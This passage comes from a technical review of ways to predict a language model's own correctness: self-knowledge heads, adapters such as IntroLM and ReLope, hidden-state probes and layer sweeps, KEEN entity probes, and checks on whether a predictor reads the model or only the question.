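Training on the extra tasks hardly changed the result on trivia, but it raised the AUROC on GSM8K, which neither version had trained on, from 0.624 to 0.752. The AUROC of trivia-trained predictors on the other tasks also generally rose with model size.

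Arithmetic is the clearest example of a head ranking questions well on a new task but giving poorly calibrated probabilities. The trivia-trained head ranked arithmetic problems very well, at 0.928, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the head also trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, its probabilities were consistently so low that its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get.

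A likely reason is that calibration requires more from the training data than ranking does. The head can rank questions using any feature that correlates with success on both the old task and the new one. To give the right probability, it must also learn how often the model succeeds at each level of that feature, which differs between tasks. Trivia questions contain no information about how often the model can complete a story. Once the training data also included LAMBADA, the head no longer gave uniformly low scores on that task.

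But training on more tasks didn't guarantee calibration on a new one. On GSM8K, the predictor trained on trivia was mostly underconfident, and the one trained on four tasks was overconfident. The improvement in the GSM8K Brier score is little evidence of better calibration, because for most problems the model answered incorrectly and the head gave a low score.

### Adding an article or a hint to the question

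Kadavath and colleagues trained the head only on questions without source material, then tested it on prompts that included some. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%.

P(IK) also rose on average when TriviaQA questions came with their accompanying Wikipedia articles, and short articles raised it more than long ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that the relevant fact is easier to find in a short article. This test did not measure whether the model's success rate rose by the same amount as P(IK).

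In the GSM8K experiments, the hints were parts of worked solutions, and P(IK) generally rose as the prompt included more of the solution. It fell when the hint was a solution to a different problem, which suggests that additional text doesn't raise the score regardless of its content. Hints with faulty reasoning, taken from the model's own failed attempts, produced lower scores than correct hints but still partly misled the predictor. This is a weakness for systems that retrieve documents, because a retrieved page can be on the right subject but wrong.

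### High success without knowledge

The name P(IK), for "I know", can mislead because the ideal score can be high even when the model doesn't understand the question. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A composite integer is a whole number above 1 that isn't prime, and 74 of the numbers in that range are composite. If a model picked numbers from the range at random, the ideal P(IK) would be about 0.75, even if the model had no idea what "composite" meant.

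The forecast in this case would be accurate, and a system could use it to decide whether to let the model answer, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model knows the answer. The same problem affects multiple-choice questions and any question with many acceptable answers. Someone studying what a model knows should use questions the model is unlikely to guess correctly.

### Adapters

Fine-tuning every weight in a large model takes a lot of compute, and it can change the answers whose correctness the head is supposed to predict. Recent work instead keeps the original weights fixed and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where a layer multiplies hidden states by a matrix W, LoRA adds to W a second matrix, ΔW, the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank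 of 32, the two thin matrices have 262,144 weights in total, 1/64 as many.

Switching the adapter off restores the original model. But an adapter that acts on every token changes the hidden states of the whole prompt, so the system has to read the question twice, once with the adapter to forecast and once without it to answer. Yax and colleagues report that their models could no longer answer questions while the forecasting adapter was on.

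### IntroLM

Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *IntroLM*, avoid the second reading by placing one additional token after the prompt and applying the adapter only there. The system works as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt with its original weights.
2. The added token attends to the whole prompt. At this token alone, the model uses the adapter.
3. A small classifier converts the added token's hidden state into a probability of success.
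4. The software discards what the model computed for the added token and starts the answer from the last prompt token.

In each adapted layer, the calculation is

HW + (HΔW) ⊙ M

where H contains the hidden states of all the tokens, one per row, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The mask M is 1 in the added token's row and 0 everywhere else, so the adapter's contribution disappears for every token in the prompt. Prompt tokens can't attend to a token that comes after them, and the answer never sees it either. The model therefore answers exactly as it would have without the forecast. The adapter adds less than 1% to the model's size.

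Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B with three kinds of prompt. The general questions came from GSM8K and two collections of exam questions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The HotpotQA prompts included reference passages and averaged about 1,500 tokens. The chat prompts were real user messages. A larger model scored the replies to these messages from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 8 counted as success. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of prompt.

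| Predictor | General questions | HotpotQA | Chat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntroLM | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| Classifier on the last prompt token, no adapter | 0.871 | 0.810 | – |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, a text-only baseline | 0.758 | 0.718 | 0.863 |

The paper emphasizes IntroLM's lead of about 14 points over the text-only baseline, but the second row matters more for choosing between a head and a probe. A classifier on the frozen model's hidden states already achieved most of that gain, and IntroLM scored 2.0 points higher than the classifier on general questions and 5.3 points higher on HotpotQA. IntroLM helped more with identifying failures on HotpotQA, where only 14% of the prompts were failures, raising the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.358 to 0.467. A random score would get about 0.14.

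The gain comes from the adapter, not the added token. Without the adapter, the added token gave an AUROC of 0.857 on general questions, slightly worse than reading the last prompt token directly. Much of the lead over the text-only baseline on HotpotQA seems to come from reading the whole prompt. When Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues trained a version on only the first 512 tokens, a typical limit for text classifiers of this kind, its AUROC was 0.778 instead of 0.863.

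IntroLM's forecasts were also used to decide which questions to send to the larger Qwen3-32B. At equal reliability, IntroLM sent on average 30% fewer general questions to the larger model than a text-only router did, and 41% fewer HotpotQA questions. The calculation assumes that the larger model is always right.

One IntroLM result raises doubts about how much of the score reflects self-knowledge. A predictor built on Qwen3-8B forecast the success of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B with an AUROC of 0.838, almost matching the 0.842 that the smaller model achieved when forecasting its own success. Kadavath and colleagues had the same concern about P(IK), and found only small model-specific effects when they compared two models. IntroLM also has no published test on a kind of task missing from its training data, so its figures should be compared with the 2022 results on familiar tasks, not with those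 on GSM8K.

*Activated LoRA* (2025) describes a related design in which adapters reuse what the base model has already computed for the prompt. One of its adapters scores the certainty of finished answers.

### Adapting a copy of one layer

In *ReLope*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) use another method to keep the forecast separate from the answer. They copy one layer of a model that answers questions about images and train an adapter on the copy. The copy takes its input from the frozen layers below and passes its output to a classifier, while the model still uses the original layer to answer. During training, they add noise to the copy's output and use a penalty to limit how much detail about the input that output retains.

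This predictor had a higher AUROC than a standard probe for all 15 combinations of three models and five datasets, by 3.5 to 10.7 points. To find the source of the gain, Zeng and colleagues tested variants on three of the datasets with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The adapter alone added only 1.2 to 1.6 points to the standard probe's AUROC. A larger classifier on the frozen hidden states, with about as many trainable weights as ReLope, added 1.9 to 2.5 points, and the full design added 4.2 to 8.1. If a probe performs poorly, a larger classifier is therefore worth trying before adapters.

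ReLope's lead over the probe was usually smaller on unfamiliar data. When Zeng and colleagues trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth, the lead ranged from 0.5 to 4.9 points. On four of the five datasets, it was smaller than after training on the dataset itself.

### Reducing the number of graded answers

Graded answers are often the scarcest training data. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number needed by training an adapter and a linear head in two stages. The first stage, which needs no reference answers, trains them to predict agreement, the share of 20 sampled answers that mean the same as the model's greedy answer. The second stage trains them further on graded questions to predict the success rate.

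The table gives the average AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B on five datasets that were represented in the training data and five that weren't.

| Training | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| 1,000 graded questions only | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Agreement, then 1,000 graded questions | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| About 560,000 graded questions only | 0.862 | 0.858 |

With the first stage, training on 1,000 graded questions worked almost as well as training on 560,000 without it. The first stage used 20 sampled answers to each of roughly 568,000 questions, or more than 11 million answers, but two per question worked about as well.

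Agreement can't fully replace graded answers. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, a head trained only on agreement had an AUROC of 0.544, close to chance. The second stage raised it to 0.821.

The results on new datasets look much better than the 2022 transfer from trivia to LAMBADA, but the training and test tasks were also more alike. Ni and colleagues note that the new datasets share the free-form format of the training questions and that most of the questions come from Wikipedia. MMLU was a harder test because its questions are multiple-choice. On MMLU, the two-stage method outperformed training on graded answers alone, even when both used all 560,000 graded questions.

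### What a trained head learns

Yax and colleagues examined what such heads pick up, using multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They compared each forecast with two properties of the model's answer. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Consistency measured how far it concentrated its probability on any one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

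where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally probable and 1 if the model puts everything on one. Suppose a model gives 91% to a wrong option and 3% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.03, but its consistency is 0.71.

The heads were trained to predict accuracy, and they did so on questions close to the training data. On questions far from the training data, their forecasts followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, after training on some medical subjects and testing on others, the forecasts correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the forecasts correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When Yax and colleagues tested heads trained on arithmetic on science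 and medicine questions, the forecasts again followed consistency more closely.

On unfamiliar subjects, such a head can detect when a model is uncertain, but it tends to miss wrong answers that the model would give with high confidence. On the medical questions, the head's predicted chance that Qwen3.5-9B would answer correctly never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, even though the model gave the correct option almost no probability on many of them.

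This may also help explain the 2022 results. Consistency usually accompanies success, so it can preserve some of the ranking on a new task. But the success rate at a given level of consistency varies between tasks, which would worsen calibration. Yax and colleagues didn't test this on free-form answers, where consistency is harder to define.

### Choosing between a head and a probe

A builder who can read a model's hidden states can fit a probe. Training a head together with the model, or with an adapter, also requires access to the weights, enough memory for training, and software that can run the modified model. If a provider returns only text, neither method is possible, but the builder can still ask the model for a percentage or train a text-only predictor on the questions.

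With only a few hundred graded questions, a probe is the safer choice. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe reached its full performance with about 2,560 graded questions. Ni and colleagues' adapter, trained on 1,000 graded questions alone, did slightly worse on familiar datasets than measuring agreement among 20 sampled answers. An adapter makes more sense with many graded questions, or with many ungraded ones for a first stage of training. Ni and colleagues got lower scores when they trained only a linear head on the frozen model than when they trained the head and adapter together.

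The designs also differ in how they affect the answer and how much work they add.

| Design | Effect on the answer | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | None | One dot product |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | Possible changes, unless the original model answers | A reading of the question by a second model |
| Adapter on every token | None if it is off during the answer | A second reading of the question |
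| IntroLM | None | One added token |
| ReLope | None | One added layer |

The case for a head is weaker when questions differ from the training data. In a direct comparison, ReLope lost most of its advantage over the probe on several of the held-out datasets. A head used on unpredictable questions needs training data from many tasks, and its probabilities need to be checked on each new task.

Either kind of predictor can also go out of date when the model changes. Wang and colleagues tested this with their adapters for scoring finished answers, using successive versions of the same models. On questions that one version answered correctly and another got wrong, adapters trained on earlier versions did worse than adapters trained on the later versions themselves. After an update, the builder should collect new answers and refit the predictor, which is much quicker for a probe.

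A probe and a head can learn from the same graded answers, so fitting the probe first takes very little extra work. The builder can then use the probe's AUROC on a kind of question left out of the training data as a baseline for judging whether a head is worth the extra training.

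## Choosing the layer and the token position

A builder has to choose which hidden state the probe or head will read. Builders usually pick one token first and then run a layer sweep, fitting a separate probe at each layer and comparing the results. A sweep takes little extra compute because a single pass over the prompt produces the hidden states for all the layers.

### Which layers do best

The first layers generally do worst in these sweeps, but the best layers differ from one sweep to another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tried every second layer of their smaller models and every fourth layer of their larger ones. The AUROC on trivia questions rose until about the middle of the network and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues found that the deepest layers of Llama 2 7B did best.

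Two other studies ran sweeps with different targets. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would differ in meaning. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, predicted the share of questions about a person or thing that a model would answer correctly.

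| Study | What the probe predicts | Token | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Whether one greedy answer is correct | Last prompt token | Level from about the middle |
| Ji and colleagues | Whether automatic measures rate the response good or bad | Last token of the query | The deepest |
| Kossen and colleagues, short answers | Whether sampled answers differ in meaning | Last prompt token, or end of the answer | Middle to late |
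| Kossen and colleagues, long answers | The same | The same | More often a peak at an intermediate layer |
| Gottesman and Geva | Share of questions about an entity answered correctly | Last token of the entity's name | About three quarters of the way up, or later |

Part of the disagreement is probably chance. When many layers do about equally well, small random differences determine which one ranks first. For Llama 3.1 8B, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues swept the layers and selected layer 14 of 32, counting from 0. On the test questions, layer 14 had an AUROC of 0.802 and layer 16 had 0.803.

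The best layer may also depend on the length of the answer. The top layers prepare the prediction of the next token. If the whole answer is "Paris", uncertainty about the next token is nearly the same as uncertainty about the answer. If the answer is a full sentence, the next token may be "The" whether or not the model will get the fact right. Kossen and colleagues suggest that this is why their probes peaked at intermediate layers more often for long answers, which averaged about 100 characters, than for short ones, which averaged 15.

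The labels may also have favoured the deep layers in Ji and colleagues' study. Their labels depended partly on how many words a response shared with a reference, and the 15 types of task called for very different kinds of response. Deep layers may contain more information about the form of the coming text, which affects word overlap even when it is unrelated to factual accuracy. None of these studies varied the label, the task and the answer length separately, so it's unclear how much each matters.

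A high score in the first few layers is a reason to check whether the probe relies on a shortcut in the question, such as its format. Kossen and colleagues found a high early-layer score for Llama 2 7B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Many of these are yes-or-no questions, which allow few different meanings, so the sampled answers tend to agree. The researchers think the probe was mostly detecting the yes-or-no format. Early layers can represent a question's format long before the model has retrieved any facts.

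### The best layer for trivia can be a poor choice for arithmetic

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used each model's best layer for trivia throughout, but they also checked how well the trivia direction would have done at the best layer for each dataset. The arithmetic results show how much the choice of layer can hurt performance.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for trivia | Arithmetic AUROC at that layer | Best arithmetic AUROC (layer) |
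|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14 | 0.860 | 0.901 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 76 | 0.835 | 0.979 (32) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 22 | 0.833 | 0.875 (20) |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 64 | 44 | 0.848 | 0.963 (52) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32 | 16 | 0.801 | 0.915 (22) |
| Ministral 8B | 36 | 18 | 0.843 | 0.859 (16) |

The researchers describe the single layer as very close to the best one for each dataset. That is fair for cities and Olympic medals, where it scored about 0.02 lower on average. On arithmetic, it scored 0.08 lower on average and 0.14 lower for the largest model. If the researchers picked the best layers using the same scores they report, these gaps are somewhat too large, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.14.

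Choosing a better layer would not have fixed the poor transfer from trivia to GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. Even at each model's best layer, the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.68.

### Selecting a layer without inflating the result

Picking the best of many probes makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose the comparison uses 75 questions the model answered correctly and 75 it answered incorrectly. The AUROC of an uninformative score then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the highest AUROC among 100 independent uninformative scores would average about 0.62. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the inflation in a real sweep is smaller, but it grows with each setting the builder tries.

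*LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports an unusually wide search over every layer, every token of the chat formatting after the question, and eight strengths of penalty on large weights. For a 28-layer model with five formatting tokens, that makes 1,120 probes. The researchers chose the probe that did best on validation questions kept out of the fitting, then ran it once on the test set.

On MATH, a set of competition problems with 1,500 validation questions, the test AUROC was at most 0.054 below the validation AUROC. On AIME, a harder competition with only 149 validation questions, the differences were much larger. AUROC fell from 0.867 on validation to 0.679 on test for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 0.761 to 0.286 for gpt-oss-20b at its highest reasoning setting.

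The test set was also too small to measure either probe well. It had 30 problems, of which Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 3 and gpt-oss-20b solved 28, so one AUROC depends on three successes and the other on two failures. But results can be unstable on large datasets too. On GSM8K, with 1,195 validation questions, the score for gpt-oss-20b at its medium setting fell from 0.921 to 0.629. Selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

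A safe procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the questions into a training set, a selection set and a test set, keeping all versions of a question together.
2. Store the hidden states at each candidate token for every layer, or for every second layer of a deep model.
3. Fit a probe for each combination on the training set, and compute its AUROC on the selection set.
4. Plot the AUROC against the layer, and choose a layer whose neighbours also do well instead of an isolated peak.
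5. If the predictor will face several kinds of question, repeat the comparison on a kind left out of the training set, and choose a layer that does well on both.
6. Refit the probe on the training and selection sets together, and run it on the test set once.

If there are too few questions for three sets, the nested cross-validation described earlier can be used instead. If there are too few even for that, a layer between two thirds and three quarters of the way up the model is a reasonable default, because most of the sweeps gave good results there.

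### The end of the question and the formatting after it

A chat prompt usually has several formatting tokens after the question, including a marker that closes the user's turn and a few tokens that open the model's turn. These tokens are the same for every question, so if their hidden states differ between two questions, the difference must have come from earlier tokens through attention. The hidden state at the last word of the question also reflects that word, which may have little to do with whether the model can answer.

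*LLMs Encode Their Failures* searched only the formatting tokens and found that no single one was always best. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best position on three of four datasets was the marker that closes the user's turn, four tokens before the end of the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the last prompt token was best in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset and reasoning setting. The paper describes its probes as sensitive to token position, so the other formatting tokens are worth including in a sweep.

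Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of coming errors at one formatting token in Google's Gemma models, the word "model" that opens the model's turn. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each hidden state x as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each vector d is the direction of one feature, the number a in front of it measures how active the feature is, and b is a constant vector. For any hidden state, most activations are zero. Researchers can often work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

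After removing the questions that Gemma 2B refused to answer, Ferrando and colleagues found one feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. That feature alone predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it is active in passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. This makes it easier to interpret than a typical probe's direction, but the researchers didn't test whether changing the feature changes the model's answers.

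A builder can also avoid choosing a token by using a probe that reads the whole prompt, as Miftakhova and Zaytsev's does.

### Reading the entity's name

Gottesman and Geva used the last token of an entity's name, such as "Napoleon" or "Empire State Building". Their method, KEEN, estimates a model's overall knowledge of the entity by predicting the model's accuracy over a set of questions about it. For example, Pythia 12B answered two thirds of 12 questions about George Washington correctly.

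They took 3,472 entities from PopQA and wrote an average of 5.3 questions about each, using templates and facts from the public database Wikidata. KEEN then works as follows:

1. Insert the name into the sentence "This document describes [name]" and run the model on it.
2. Take the hidden states at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way up.
3. Rescale each number to run from 0 to 1 across the entities, and average the three vectors to get one vector z.
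4. Fit a weight vector θ so that σ(θ·z) is as close as possible to the model's accuracy on that entity, where σ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn any number into one between 0 and 1.

The choice of three layers turned out not to matter much, since neither one layer nor five gave a clearly different result.

Across six models, the predicted accuracy for new entities had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the actual accuracy. A correlation of 0.64 means the predictions account for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between entities. Some of the remaining variation is noise in the measured accuracy. With about five questions per entity, the measured accuracy can have a standard deviation of up to 0.22 around the accuracy that many more questions would show.

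Questions about famous entities are easier for models, so Gottesman and Geva compared KEEN with the number of views of each entity's Wikipedia page. Page views correlated with accuracy at 0.32 at most. This is a weak baseline, because a few pages get far more views than the rest, and ordinary correlation handles such skewed numbers badly.

The researchers also tried the logarithm of page views with a threshold, which is a fairer comparison. They report that KEEN still did better in every setting except predicting the accuracy of Vicuna 13B's biographies. There, the change raised the correlation for page views from 0.37 to 0.65, close to KEEN's 0.66. KEEN's advantage over fame is therefore probably smaller than the main comparison suggests.

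KEEN can also predict the accuracy of longer text. When Gottesman and Geva trained the probe on question answering and applied it to biographies, its scores correlated at about 0.6 with the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. Training directly on biographies gave correlations of 0.66 to 0.77.

### When the model learns or forgets

If KEEN measures what a model knows, its score should rise when the model learns more. Gottesman and Geva tested this by training Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 entities, one at a time, without refitting the probe. On average, accuracy on the chosen entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18. The training doesn't change how famous an entity is, so this result is better evidence that the probe measures something about the model than the page-view comparison is.

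The same training made the model less accurate on questions about other entities, but those entities' KEEN scores barely changed. For 85 of these entities, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the score rose from 0.46 to 0.49.

To find out why, the researchers took the hidden states for the entity's name from an intermediate layer of the retrained model and inserted them just before its last layer, skipping the layers in between. This brought accuracy back to within 0.01 of its original level on average. The intermediate hidden states still contained the facts, but the later layers no longer turned them into answers.

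A probe on the entity's name can therefore miss failures that happen later in the network. It also can't distinguish between two questions about the same entity. Gottesman and Geva give the example of a model that knows a fair amount about Napoleon but not which military academy he attended. A question like "How does exercise influence mental health?" has no entity to probe.

These limits make the last prompt token the better choice for predicting whether a single answer will be correct. The entity's name is more useful for deciding which subjects need a search or further training, because one score applies to every question about the entity.

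### Why the information is there before the answer

A probe can find a signal before the first answer token because much of the retrieval of a fact, or the failure to retrieve it, happens while the model is still processing the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues traced how Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters recall facts, and found the same pattern that others had found in earlier models. In the early layers, attention gathers the parts of a name at its last token. In later layers, particular attention heads, units that each carry out their own attention step, copy the relevant fact from there to the end of the prompt.

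Ji and colleagues found a related pattern when they measured how strongly each token of a query influenced their probe's estimate. Unfamiliar names and other key terms had the most influence. In a question about when early amniotes split into two groups, the word "amniotes" had a strong influence, and the model gave the wrong date.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues then looked for features that depend on whether the model knows an entity. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out the rest. For each feature at the last token of the name, they computed

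separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

and the reverse for features that mark unknown entities. To find general features, they ranked each one by its lowest score across the four types of entity.

The best features worked for all four types. One was active for LeBron James and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another for the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine". Separation rose through the early layers of the 2-billion-parameter model and levelled off around layer 9 of 26. Most of the best layers for predicting correctness come later, which makes sense if the model has to recognize a name before it can look up a fact about it.

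The next experiment changed the features while the model was running, a method known as steering. The researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction d to the hidden state,

x_new = x + αd

at the last token of the name and at the formatting tokens after the question. They asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities, and it refused some of them without any steering. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100%. Strengthening the "known" feature lowered them slightly, and in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply.

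Steering also affected recall. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced how much the fact-copying attention heads attended to the name, even when the model knew the entity. Strengthening the "known" feature had the opposite effect.

The effects on refusal were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vector was also about twice as long as the hidden state. Steering this strong shows that the direction can control refusal, but normal variation in the feature may have a smaller effect. The result from altering the weights doesn't have this problem, because that method removes the direction instead of exaggerating it.

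### A default refusal that recognition switches off

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a summary in the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, the model refuses by default, and features for known entities suppress that refusal. Anthropic's researchers hypothesize that hallucinations often occur when this suppression goes wrong. For example, a name could be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even though the model doesn't have the fact needed to answer.

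The Gemma results fit this account but don't confirm that it holds for that model. The "unknown" feature could be part of a default refusal that recognition normally suppresses, or it could detect unfamiliar names directly.

The forum post extends Ferrando and colleagues' English-only work to prompts that include Arabic. It reports shared entity features in layers 4 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B, most densely at layer 10. In one example of recognition without knowledge, the model was asked in Arabic about the Eiffel Tower and confidently placed it in Dubai. Steering worked on this false answer as it did on true ones.

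### What steering adds to a probe's score

A probe's AUROC shows that a hidden state contains information related to correctness, but not that the model uses it. Steering shows that the model's refusals depend on the "known" and "unknown" directions, but a correctness probe may read different directions. Ferrando and colleagues steered the features for names, but they predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.732, from a different feature at a different token.

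In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiments, the questions that led to "I don't know" had the lowest scores on the correctness direction, which is some indirect evidence that this direction overlaps with one that controls refusal.

A builder with access to the model's weights could test the link directly by removing the "unknown" direction and rerunning the probe on the same questions. If the probe's AUROC fell sharply, it would be relying largely on whether names are familiar. The probe would probably do worst on questions like the one about Napoleon's military academy, where the name is familiar but the fact is missing.

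## Checking that the probe reads the model and not only the question

Whether a name is familiar depends on the question as well as the model. Most language models have learned the same famous names, so a probe that responds to familiar names could predict a model's errors without detecting anything specific to that model.

A high AUROC may mean that the probe detects something specific to this model, such as whether it has retrieved the fact it needs, or only that the probe detects which questions are hard for any model. In the second case, another program could make the same forecast from the question's text.

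### The case for each explanation

Language models train on overlapping text, so they tend to know and miss the same facts. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. If two models each got 60% of the questions right and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on only 52%. A predictor that estimates how hard a question is for models in general can therefore do well on any of these models.

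Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence for this explanation in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They used adapters to train each model to forecast, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly and whether another model would. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model that answers | Forecast by the same model | Forecast by another model |
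|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 (Llama 3 70B) |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.753 (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, first run | 0.730 | 0.737 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.728 | 0.703 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, second run | 0.719 | 0.751 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.756 | 0.714 (Qwen2.5-7B) |

The other model forecast better in three of the six comparisons. Some models are better forecasters in general, but averaging both directions within a pair removes that difference. Self-prediction then has an advantage of about 0.01 in each pair, which is no larger than the difference between the two runs in which Qwen2.5-7B forecast its own success.

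Xiao and colleagues emphasize accuracy instead, reporting that Llama 3 70B's predictions of its own success were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B's predictions for Llama were right 78.2% of the time. That comparison is almost uninformative, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU correctly, so always predicting success would be right about as often. The AUROC figures support their conclusion better. Hidden states also seem to contain much information about general difficulty, since *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found that probes predicted how hard people find a problem better than they predicted the model's own success rate.

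The best evidence that a probe reads the model is that an entity's KEEN score rose after Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 7B on more information about that entity. A predictor that used only the entity's name would have given the same score before and after the training.

Both explanations can be true, because a hidden state can reflect the general difficulty of a question as well as what the model has learned. The practical problem is to find out how much each contributes.

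### When the difference matters

If the model stays the same and new questions resemble the graded ones, it matters little whether the probe reads the model or only the question. Suppose a model often fails on tax law and a predictor gives low scores to all tax questions. Those scores are useful whether they come from the model's memory or from the word "tax". But if a text-only baseline does equally well, the builder can use it instead of the probe and won't need access to the model's weights.

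The difference matters when the subjects change, because learning that a model gets tax questions wrong doesn't help a predictor with chemistry questions. A predictor that relies on the subject can also be wrong within a familiar one. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes a model that is weak in history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. Such a predictor would wrongly expect the model to fail on questions about Lincoln.

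Whether a probe reads the model or only the question also matters when the model changes. If a developer trains a model further on medical texts, a text-only predictor will keep predicting failure on medical questions until someone grades new answers and refits it. A probe that reads the model's knowledge might adjust without refitting, as KEEN did when Llama 2 learned new facts, though KEEN did not detect the decline on facts that Llama 2 became worse at recalling.

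### Features of the question that predict errors

A predictor can do well by recognizing only a question's subject when the model's success rate varies widely between subjects. Seo and colleagues show this for Llama 3 8B on ParaRel, a collection of factual questions grouped by the kind of fact they ask for, such as a person's field of work. The model got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong in many groups, so a predictor that only identified the group would rank the questions well.

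The format of the question also affects the success rate. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, while a guess at a name is almost always wrong. Suppose half the questions on a test are yes-or-no and the other half ask for a name, and the model gets 50% of the yes-or-no questions and 10% of the name questions right. A predictor that gives one score to every yes-or-no question and a lower score to every name question has an AUROC of 0.74, even though it can't tell apart any two questions of the same format.

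Incomplete answer keys let a predictor score well by predicting the grader's mistakes instead of the model's. For a ParaRel question about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, the key accepts only "physics". Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, so the grader would mark "mathematics" wrong. If this happens often, a predictor can learn that answers to questions about people's fields of work tend to be marked wrong. An even looser question, from the dataset SimpleQuestions, is to name a TV action show, and the listed answer is "Genji Tsushin Agedama". Correcting the key would remove this shortcut and reduce the predictor's apparent skill.

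Some questions have answers that change with time, such as "How old is Barack Obama?" A predictor can learn to associate such wording with errors. Other questions have no factual answer. The SelfAware dataset labels questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable. Seo and colleagues point out that this label would be the same for a small model, a large model or a person, so sorting these questions tests reading comprehension rather than self-knowledge.

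Popularity is harder to classify because a person's fame doesn't depend on the model, but it strongly affects whether the model has learned facts about them. This is why page views were competitive with KEEN. Prompt length can also predict errors, as the length-only predictor for programming tasks showed.

Most of these shortcuts, unlike incomplete answer keys, predict real errors. They are a problem only if someone mistakes them for information about the model or uses the predictor where the pattern no longer holds.

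### Predicting Llama's errors without Llama

Looking for shortcuts one at a time will always miss some, so Seo and colleagues measure their combined effect. They use a text encoder, a model that turns a text into one vector representing its meaning. Theirs, sBERT, has 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than Llama 3 8B. The method works as follows:

1. Ask Llama the questions and grade its answers.
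2. Turn each question into a vector with sBERT.
3. Train a small neural network to predict Llama's grades from these vectors.
4. Measure the network's AUROC on test questions. This is the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE.
5. Train a network of the same design on Llama's hidden states, and compare the two results.

The predictor in step 3 receives Llama's grades during training but none of its hidden states, so any success must come from patterns in the questions. Seo and colleagues ran the comparison twice on ParaRel, first with training and test questions from the same 15 groups, then with test questions from 16 other groups. They repeated both with Llama 3 70B.

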